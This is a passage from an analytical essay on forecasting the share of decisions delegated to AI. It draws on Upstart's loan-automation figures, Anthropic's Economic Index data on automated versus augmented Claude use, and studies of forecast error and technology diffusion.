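The curve is 15 points too high in 2021 and six points too high in 2024. The early years gave the right direction but a poor estimate of the speed, because the speed varied from year to year. The log-odds rose by 0.54 in the first year, hardly at all between 2020 and 2021, and by about 0.8 between 2022 and 2023. Someone who refitted the curve in 2021 to the two latest figures would have concluded that automation had stopped rising at 70%.

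Part of the later rise probably reflects a change in who was borrowing. When interest rates went up, Upstart's business shrank from about 1.3 million loans in 2021 to fewer than half a million in 2023. Upstart had also introduced small loans, which may be easier to automate. The share of loans that were fully automated rose by 17 percentage points over those two years, but their number fell by more than half, so a rising share doesn't always mean that software is making more decisions.

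Upstart's figures also depend on the definition used. They count only loans that borrowers received, so they leave out refused applications. Upstart's model assessed applicants' risk throughout the period, while its staff mostly checked documents and confirmed details such as income. On a strict view, the share of loans that needed no checks by staff rose from 53% to 91%, but the share of credit judgements made by software may have been close to 100% from the start.

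### A crossing that reversed

In most projections, a share that has crossed the threshold stays above it. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, contains a counterexample. Anthropic classifies a conversation as *automated* if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as *augmented* if the user learns, asks for feedback or works through the task with Claude. The figures below are for Claude.ai, the version for individual users. The two columns don't add to 100% because some conversations fit neither category.

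| Data from | Automated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | About 49% | About 47% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% |

Automated use moved ahead in the August 2025 data, published in the September report, but had fallen behind again by November. The change was largest in what Anthropic calls directive conversations, in which Claude completes a task with minimal back-and-forth. Their share of all conversations rose from 27% in January to 39% in August. A logistic curve through those two figures gives 45% in November and passes 50% in early 2026, but the actual share in November was 32%.

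In its January report, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It also argued that the underlying trend was still towards automation, because the November share was higher than it had been in January 2025, and that the August spike "overstated how quickly it was materializing". This is possible, but three measurements that go up and then down can't establish a trend, and each covered only a week of use.

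In the next edition, published in March, Anthropic (2026) reported that augmented use had risen slightly in February 2026, to 53% according to the trade publication PPC Land. Automation also fell sharply in traffic through Anthropic's API, where Anthropic had earlier found automated patterns in 77% of business use. At least part of that fall may be a measurement effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to a large share of API traffic, and it splits one piece of work into many smaller calls that Anthropic labels as separate tasks.

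The March report also weakens Anthropic's earlier idea that growing familiarity with AI might explain the original rise in delegation. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to work through a task with Claude, and less likely to hand it over completely. The two groups may be different kinds of people, though, since Anthropic didn't follow the same users over time.

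By June, Anthropic (2026) had replaced the week-long samples with continuous ones. The main text of that edition gives no overall split between automated and augmented use, so it doesn't show which is more common. In mid-November, Anthropic's index page still listed 26 June as its update date.

The June edition offers some support for the idea that product features change how much people delegate. Anthropic rated the autonomy users gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and office tools. About two-thirds of the gap came from users giving Claude more autonomy on the same kinds of task. For example, the median session that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and office tools but one human prompt in Claude Code. The gap remained when both products ran the same model.

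Automation can also fall in every product while rising overall, if people move to the more automated product. Suppose 20% of use is through the API, where 77% of use is automated, and 80% is on Claude.ai, where 49% is automated. The overall automated share is about 55%. If the API then grows to 60% of use while the automated shares fall to 70% and 45%, the overall share rises to 60%. The traffic shares and the 70% are invented, but Anthropic reports that programming work is moving from Claude.ai to the API. A forecaster who follows one product, one bank or one hospital system could therefore see a reversal that didn't happen across the sector.

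### How errors grow with the horizon

Individual cases show what can go wrong but not how large an error to expect. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond measured forecast errors systematically in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), using historical costs for 53 technologies. They went back to earlier years, fitted a trend to a short stretch of data before each one, projected it forward, and compared the projection with the actual costs.

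They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that it changes by the same amount each year on average but by more or less in any particular year. In the simplest version of their model, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of the yearly deviations, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ comes from future deviations, which partly cancel out. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the average speed, and this error never cancels out. The two are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that, the misjudged speed dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

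Farmer and Lafond found that this approach described the errors for many technologies well once they allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years and bad years to follow bad ones, which makes the errors larger. The next table applies the simple formula to the log-odds of AI's decision share in the 11-year example, where the share starts at 10% and the log-odds rise by 0.20 a year. It assumes the forecast is based on five past yearly changes. One column uses an invented K of 0.10, and the other uses 0.28, roughly the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log-odds at Upstart.

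| Years ahead | Central forecast | 80% range if K is 0.10 | 80% range if K is 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11–14% | 8–17% |
| 5 | 23% | 17–31% | 9–48% |
| 11 | 50% | 32–68% | 11–89% |

If AI's share of decisions in a sector varies as much as Upstart's automated share did, five years of data are enough to usefully forecast the next year or two, but are almost no help in predicting the crossing date. A whole sector would probably vary less, because fast and slow organisations would partly balance each other. But the formula leaves out ceilings and changes in definition, which caused some of the largest errors in the cases above.

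Technology costs are probably easier to forecast than delegation. The cost of a solar panel can keep falling by the same percentage for decades, but the share of decisions delegated to AI has to level off at or below 100%. Farmer and Lafond also left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so their results describe technologies that kept getting cheaper. AI will probably get cheaper too, but a hospital that keeps people in charge of discharges for legal reasons won't hand those decisions to software just because it costs half as much.

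### Does software spread faster?

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lags ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to less than ten years for the internet, and newer technologies generally spread faster.

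Some of the apparent speed-up may be an artifact of the data, since records that end in 2003 can't show a 45-year lag for a technology invented in the 1980s. Still, there are good reasons to expect software to arrive quickly. A company can copy it at almost no cost, deliver it over the internet and update every customer's version overnight, whereas each reactor or robotaxi has to be built individually.

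But Comin and Hobijn measured how long a technology takes to arrive in a country, not how long it takes to reach half of its possible uses. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the arrival lags of rich and poor countries had become more alike over time, while the difference in how intensively they used each technology had grown. Intensity is the relevant measure for delegation. AI chatbots reached most countries within months, but in the financial conversations studied by Bilal and colleagues, people almost never asked them to make a decision.

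In January 2026, Anthropic estimated from three months of data that use of Claude per person would become equal across American states in two to five years. That is about ten times as fast as important 20th-century technologies, which took around half a century to spread fully across the country. In March, with six months of data, Anthropic revised the estimate to five to nine years. This is still fast by historical standards, but use could become equal at a low level as well as a high one. Across countries, the gaps in use widened slightly.

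The adoption of past machines is therefore a fair guide to some of the delays in delegating decisions to AI, but not all. Of the four obstacles that Lyft's chief financial officer named, hardware matters much less for software that approves loans or schedules operations, but regulation, operational problems and public opposition could still affect it. Safety-critical uses also need field trials, which take time even when the software costs nothing to copy.

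Upstart may be the best available evidence of how fast delegation can grow when hardware doesn't limit it. The log-odds of its automated share rose by an average of about 0.37 a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a sector that started at 10% would reach 50% in six years instead of 11. But Upstart built its business around automated lending, and a whole sector also includes lenders that have barely started automating.
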